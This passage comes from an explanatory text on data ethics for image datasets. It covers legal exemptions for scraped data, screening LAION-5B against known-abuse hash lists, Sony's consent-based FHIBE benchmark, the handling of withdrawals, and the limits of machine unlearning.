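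A résumé on a forgotten web page is public, but its owner has some protection because few people will ever come across it. Legal scholars call this "practical obscurity". Gathering millions of such pages into one searchable table removes that protection, even though each page was already public.

Hong and colleagues want state legislatures to exclude indiscriminately scraped data from the exemption unless the developer can show that the person knowingly allowed unrestricted reuse and that the site's terms permitted scraping. Sensitive data and children's data would never be exempt.

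Curators can reasonably reply that many of the captions with names and sensitive facts came from news sites, which the present laws arguably exempt as widely distributed media. Hong and colleagues concede that the exemption may cover part of CommonPool. Their proposal also requires proof that nobody could supply for billions of items, so it would effectively ban large-scale scraping by the organisations the laws cover, harming useful projects as well as careless ones. Scheuerman and colleagues, though critical of scraping, observe that researchers need it for audits and that outlawing it might give content providers too much power. Hong and colleagues' own audit depended on downloading millions of scraped images.

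The reply is convincing for ordinary names in news stories but much weaker for passports, card numbers and children's medical details. Nobody needs those to train a general image model, and developers can search for them. A narrower rule requiring developers to look for such items and publish how well the search worked would address the audit's worst findings without making scraping illegal.

Current law may be less clear about children than Hong and colleagues suggest. They read Oregon's consent requirement for children's data as applying whatever the source, but it covers "personal data", which Oregon defines to exclude publicly available information. A company could therefore argue that the requirement doesn't cover a child's picture on an open news page. A team can avoid this uncertainty by removing such pictures.

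### LAION-5B and matching known abuse images

Some material is illegal to possess even if it was publicly available. LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, listed about five billion images. In December 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford, reported that it included links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline, but developers had already trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a version without the links investigators had identified.

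A research team must not search a dataset by eye for images of child sexual abuse. Opening or saving one may be a crime even when the purpose is to delete it, and seeing one can be traumatic. The team should instead compare hashes of the dataset's images with lists of hashes of confirmed abuse images. Organisations with legal authority to examine the material keep these lists, including the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. A match identifies a known image without anyone having to open it.

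Screening tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA use perceptual hashes because an ordinary hash changes when a website recompresses a picture. A perceptual hash describes the pattern of light and dark across an image, so altered copies of the same picture get similar hashes. The software reports a match when two hashes differ by less than a set amount.

1. Arrange access before the download starts. The lists are confidential, so a small team will usually need a screening service or a partner organisation.
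2. Compare the image addresses with lists of known addresses, and never visit the ones that match.
3. Download the remaining images into temporary memory, compute each perceptual hash there and compare it with the list before saving anything to disk.
4. If an image matches, discard it unseen and report the address to the national hotline. Get legal advice beforehand on what to record, since the rules differ between countries.
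5. Tell the dataset's curator, so that other users do not download the same image.
6. Repeat the comparison when the lists grow.

Screening against a list of known abuse images finds only images that somebody has already examined. Classifiers can look for new ones, but they make mistakes, and the team cannot check their results by eye as it can with résumés. The team can accurately report that it screened all images against a named list on a given date and removed the matches, but this does not show that the dataset contains no abuse images.

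Curators should screen before release, because LAION's cleaned table could not remove images that users had already downloaded. Anyone who still has images from the original LAION-5B should seek legal advice about deleting them and, if they need the data, start again from the cleaned table. CommonPool's makers acknowledge that their dataset overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, so its users have good reason to check their copies too.

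## Collecting data with consent and honouring withdrawal

The precautions in the previous section limit the harm from data collected without consent. A team can instead ask people first, as Sony AI did for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). Developers use FHIBE to test whether computer vision systems work equally well for different groups of people. According to Nature Asia's *Towards fairer human image datasets* (2025), it contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions. Sony AI published it in *Nature* in November 2025. Some of its makers had earlier criticised the Creative Commons loophole, and they used FHIBE to try out their own recommendations.

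### Recruitment, pay and ethics review

Sony AI hired data vendors, companies that recruit people to supply and label data. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how the team compared ten vendors, gave six a small trial and chose four after reviewing their security and privacy arrangements. According to the companion *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), vendors had to show Sony the text and pictures of every recruitment advertisement before using it.

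Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test, because all the project's materials were in English. Vendors excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. They probably excluded the last three states because of their biometric data laws, which give residents some of the strongest legal rights in the US over scans of their faces.

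The vendors had to pay participants at least their country's minimum wage for the time the work took, and tell them the rate before they started. Where a country had no minimum wage, the vendor proposed a rate for Sony to approve.

WCG, a company that runs ethics boards, judged the risk to participants minimal and approved the project before collection began. Sony's lawyers and AI ethics office, along with outside lawyers, also reviewed the project and assessed its effect on privacy.

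### What participants agreed to

Everyone recognisable in a picture had to sign a consent form, including the second person in pictures of two people. They agreed that Sony could publish their images and information about them, use the data for the project's stated purposes, and transfer it to countries with weaker data protection than their own. Sony also required vendors to warn people in the invitation that strangers might misuse their pictures, for example to make deepfakes or false online identities.

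The team limited the personal information it collected. It asked for pronouns instead of gender identity or sex, which project lead Alice Xiang considers more sensitive (AIhub, *Interview with Alice Xiang*, 2025). Participants could decline to answer some questions, and Sony publishes details such as disability, pregnancy and weight only as totals. The team left out children, although including them would have made the benchmark more useful.

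Participants could submit photographs they already had, so the images date from 2011 to 2024. This made taking part easier, but it allowed someone to copy a stranger's picture from the web and sign the form as that person. Sony ran reverse image searches to catch this, though Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that such searches are not fully accurate. The team also rejected pictures whose consent it could not validate and pictures that showed logos or other people's copyrighted material.

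Bystanders had not signed consent forms, so annotators marked them and the team removed their whole bodies by inpainting, in which software fills the gap with plausible background. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), the team preferred this to blurring because it protects privacy better and keeps the scene intact. The team also removed 25 kinds of private detail from the pictures, including number plates, signatures and text on envelopes, and replaced exact coordinates with the city and country that the participant had reported.

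### What FHIBE cost and what it revealed

The project took three years, or about five counting Xiang's estimate of the earlier research. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. Collection cost roughly $30 per published image, and the total was roughly $74 per image, excluding the work of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

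Tests with FHIBE revealed biases that earlier test sets had not shown. In the team's post *FHIBE*, a project member reports that face detection and matching systems generally did better on younger people and people with lighter skin, though results varied by system and task. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, misgendered people because of their hairstyles. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, disproportionately associated people of African ancestry with rural settings and, in some answers, with crime.

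These findings depend on the details that participants gave about themselves, which let a developer separate the effect of skin tone from that of hairstyle or lighting. But the groups are small. The team planned for 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, with an average of about 40 people in each, and older people are under-represented. FHIBE is therefore better suited to finding large differences between groups than to measuring small ones.

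### Why FHIBE is for testing

Sony's licence forbids training AI systems on FHIBE, except to develop methods that detect or reduce bias. Xiang told AIhub that the team did not want anyone to train race or gender classifiers on the demographic labels. Users also may not try to identify participants or infer their religion, ethnicity or politics, or use the data to evaluate tools for policing or emotion recognition.

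Restricting FHIBE to evaluation also makes it easier to honour withdrawal of consent, because testing a model on a picture does not change the model. If the person in the picture later withdraws, developers do not have to remove the picture's influence from a trained model. The exception for bias mitigation weakens this advantage, because retraining a model on FHIBE pictures can leave traces of them in its weights.

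### How far consent can scale

CommonPool, the web-scraped dataset that Hong and colleagues audited, has 12.8 billion items, about 1.24 million times as many as FHIBE. At $30 each, collecting that many pictures would cost about $380 billion.

That figure exaggerates the cost of consent, because many web pictures show no people and a training image does not need FHIBE's detailed labels. If a simpler process cost $1 per picture, a collection as large as the openly licensed one behind CommonCanvas (70 million pictures) would cost $70 million, and one the size of CommonPool would cost $12.8 billion. A large company could afford $70 million, but a university group could not.

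Collecting data with consent has limits besides cost. Somebody has to answer withdrawal requests for as long as the dataset exists, and this work grows with the number of participants. A team cannot get consent from everyone in a busy market, and if it erases the bystanders, the training data will contain no crowds. Requiring consent also excludes old photographs of people whom nobody can trace.

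A more realistic plan is to use openly licensed pictures of landscapes, objects and buildings, and to pay people for pictures in which someone is recognisable. Xiang hopes that smaller training sets and better collection methods will "meet in the middle". FHIBE shows that the collection methods can work for ten thousand images, but it doesn't show that they can supply enough data for a general image model.

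### Is paid consent free and informed?

A participant can understand "we will use your picture to check whether face detectors are fair" much more easily than "we may use your picture to train AI", which covers systems nobody has designed yet. FHIBE's licence keeps the uses close to the first description, but the wording Sony prescribed for the invitations was broader and mentioned developing AI systems as well as evaluating them.

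Data collected for a narrow purpose can still be misused, in ways that participants can know about in general but not foresee in detail. Sony warned them about deepfakes, but someone who signed in 2023 could hardly have judged how convincing deepfakes would be three years later. A curator can reduce this problem by contacting participants again before allowing a new use. Curators of scraped data cannot do this, but Sony could, because it has stored its participants' names and e-mail addresses separately.

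The English test is also a weak check on understanding. Participants had two tries to answer two of three multiple-choice questions correctly. If each question had four options, someone who guessed every answer would pass about 29% of the time. A team would learn more by asking a few questions about the form itself, in the participant's own language. Sony's documents describe what the company required of its vendors but don't show how well participants understood what they had signed.

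Whether consent was freely given depends partly on the pay. A large payment may persuade somebody in need to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse, while a small one takes advantage of them. The minimum wage is a compromise, but it covers only the time spent taking pictures, not the years of public access to a person's face. It also gives people in poorer countries less money for the same exposure. A single worldwide rate would remove that inequality, but would put the strongest financial pressure on the poorest participants.

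FHIBE's best safeguard is that people who withdraw keep their pay, so someone who signed because they needed the money can change their mind the next day without losing it. Consent is therefore reasonably informed and free for the purpose of testing. The same form would not justify training a general image generator, because participants could not have known what they were agreeing to and could not have fully withdrawn from the trained model.

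### Consent by default setting

ScrapeGraphAI-100k was built from reports that a program sends by default about its users' activity. Brach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody asked the users to agree to public release, and call the arrangement "weaker than opt-in consent".

A user who knew about the reporting could reasonably have assumed that the company wanted the data in order to improve the program. Publishing the records is a different use, so a user's failure to object to the reporting is weak evidence of consent to publication. The records also contain the names of people who never used the program. An automatic scan found names in about 40,600 records (43.3%). Many belong to authors or business contacts listed on public pages, and the team kept them because the dataset tests the extraction of such details.

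The same scan found strings formatted like passwords or access keys in at least 52 records. Brach and colleagues did not check whether any of them work, left them in the first release, and offer to remove them on request. The team should have deleted the strings itself, since it knew which records contained them and the owners probably don't.

The company acknowledges a removal request within 24 hours and, if it accepts the request, publishes a corrected version of the dataset within 30 days. It also corrects a smaller dataset made for fine-tuning, but it does not promise to correct the model that the team trained on that smaller dataset and released. The dataset's Apache 2.0 licence does not require users to delete anything, so older versions may remain in use.

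### Duties after release

FHIBE's users have to accept such a duty. They must register with a name, organisation, e-mail address and purpose before they can download the images, and agree to delete old versions. If a participant withdraws, by e-mail or through the website, Sony works through these steps:

1. It verifies the person's identity and confirms which data they want to withdraw.
2. It deletes the data within 30 days, including its internal records where appropriate.
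3. It replaces the removed images and publishes a new version.
4. It e-mails all registered users and tells them to delete the previous version.

Sony also promises not to keep anyone's data for more than 20 years. The replacement images help keep the groups balanced, but scores from different versions may not be exactly comparable, so a paper should name the version it used.

The GDPR imposes similar duties on curators who rely on consent. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the curator must normally respond within a month. If the curator has to erase data, it must tell everyone who received a copy, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. Researchers may also refuse to erase data if doing so would seriously impair their research, so curators can sometimes keep data that participants may expect them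 to erase.

In October 2026 Sony moved FHIBE to Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, and ended the licences of everyone who had already downloaded it. Sony's *Fair Human-centric Image Benchmark Website Terms of Use* (2026) require those users to delete all their copies and download FHIBE again if they still need it. A curator can require this only if users accepted terms beforehand. Sony can hold users to those terms, but it cannot see whether they have kept a copy.

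### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Earlier datasets had much weaker controls. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces and people. The makers had withdrawn two of the datasets in April 2019, after an investigation criticised how they collected the pictures: MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of faces, and DukeMTMC, camera footage of people at Duke University. The table shows what the researchers found about two years later.

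| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | Still on two public archives | Not found |
| Derived datasets still online with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in 2020 papers, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

If the sample is representative, papers from 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives about 270 times and DukeMTMC about 365 times. These are minimums, because the researchers could not find every derivative and did not count use outside published research.

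Most of the continued use was through derivatives, such as cropped or cleaned versions, and someone who downloaded one might not have known that the original had been withdrawn. The makers also gave little explanation. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's makers apologised for breaking ethics board guidelines, but not through an official channel. The websites went blank or offline, which also removed the licences.

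Those licences had not worked well even before the withdrawal. MS-Celeb-1M's licence forbade redistribution and commercial use, but only three of the 21 repositories with models trained on the dataset repeated the non-commercial condition. Peng and colleagues recommend that dataset makers state whether a licence covers trained models, keep the dataset's page online after removing the files, and announce the withdrawal wherever copies remain.

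*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports only four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. The two counts came from different searches, so they do not show that use fell.

*Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit that found abusive and stereotyped material in the web-scraped dataset LAION-400M, argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because the data keep circulating while researchers who want to study the harm lose access. This is a good reason to keep documentation and totals public, and perhaps to give auditors supervised access, but it doesn't justify distributing someone's portrait after they have asked for its removal.

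### Pictures that have disappeared from the web

Most people never write to a curator, but many delete their pictures or make them private. Alsudais (2025), in *Training Vision AI Models with Public Data*, measured how often this happens by randomly sampling about 1,000 items from each of five research datasets and visiting their original web addresses four times between May 2021 and December 2023.

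| Dataset | Main source | Gone by December 2023 | Increase since May 2021 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Many websites, mostly Flickr | 51.8% | 4.2 |
| AVSpeech | YouTube | 21.4% | 6.5 |
| ActivityNet | YouTube | 19.7% | 4.3 |
| Open Images | Flickr | 12.8% | 3.7 |
| YouTube-BoundingBoxes | YouTube | 10.5% | 3.6 |

Each percentage for December 2023 has a margin of error of up to four points. A missing item is not necessarily a refusal, since websites close and platforms delete accounts. YouTube gives reasons for videos being unavailable, and for 202 of the 497 missing videos in the three YouTube samples, the reason was that the uploader had made the video private. These uploaders had deliberately limited who could watch, although Alsudais did not ask whether they objected to AI training.

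A URL table partly respects an uploader's decision to delete a picture or make it private, because new users can no longer download it. A dataset that distributes files still includes the picture, and anyone who downloaded it earlier still has a copy. Curators of both kinds of dataset could recheck the URLs before each release and drop pictures that are no longer public. This would also remove pictures that disappeared for other reasons, but that loss is acceptable for most datasets.

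### Removing data from a trained model

Deleting a picture from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Alsudais cites experiments by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who extracted more than a thousand training images, including photographs of individual people, from image generators. Models store only some of their training pictures closely enough to be extracted, but a person who withdraws cannot know whether theirs is one of them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A request for removal can therefore sometimes apply to the model too.

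The only certain way to remove the influence of withdrawn data from a trained model is to retrain the model without that data. This takes little compute for a small classifier, but for a large model it can take as much as the original training. Developers can reduce the compute needed by dividing the data into groups in advance, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. With 20 equal groups, one withdrawal means retraining one model, or 5% of the work.

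The method avoids less retraining as withdrawal requests accumulate. If k withdrawals fall at random among S groups, the expected share of groups to retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ. For 20 groups, that is 40% after ten withdrawals and 92% after fifty. Each model also trains on only a twentieth of the data, which usually makes the combined system less accurate. The method therefore suits small models with few withdrawals better than large language models.

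Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining from scratch. Developers train the finished model a little more so that it stops reproducing the withdrawn material. It is hard to show that the information has gone, because a model can stop producing a text and still contain it. In experiments on language models, researchers have recovered supposedly removed material by training the model briefly on related text or by storing its weights at lower precision.

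Even full retraining can have side effects. In the experiment on e-mail addresses described in the previous section, removing some addresses and retraining led the new model to reveal others. A developer that runs the model itself can also block certain outputs with a filter, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filter.

A curator should therefore not promise participants that unlearning will delete their data from a model. It can promise to leave their data out of future training and, if it has the means, to retrain its own models without their data by a stated date. It should tell them about this limit before they sign. FHIBE's participants agreed that withdrawal would not affect technology that others had already derived from their data. Participants give up much more by agreeing to this for a training set than for a test set.

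### A removal procedure

If the nurse in the clinic's photograph asks a curator to remove her picture, the curator can take these steps, each of which is only partly effective.

| Step | What the curator does | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive the request | Publish a contact address and let people search by web address or by uploading the picture | The nurse does not know that the dataset exists |
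| 2. Confirm it | Ask only for what is needed to connect her with the picture, and not for a passport if a link is enough | A scraped dataset has no record of who is in the picture |
| 3. Find all copies | Compare ordinary and perceptual hashes, and search the captions for her name | Heavy cropping, or a different picture of her |
| 4. Delete | Remove the image, caption, labels and face coordinates from the current files, backups and the curator's own derived datasets | Copies that the curator does not hold |
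| 5. Publish a new version | Withdraw the old version and record the number of removals, without listing the addresses | Someone who kept the old version can compare the two and see what is missing |
| 6. Tell users | E-mail everyone who downloaded the dataset and ask them to confirm deletion | Anonymous downloads, and users who ignore the message |
| 7. Follow the derivatives | Write to the makers of known copies and derived datasets, and to the sites that host them | Derivatives that nobody has reported, or licences that require no deletion |
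| 8. Deal with models | Leave the picture out of all future training, and retrain the curator's own models where possible | Models that other people trained, and weights that they have already released |
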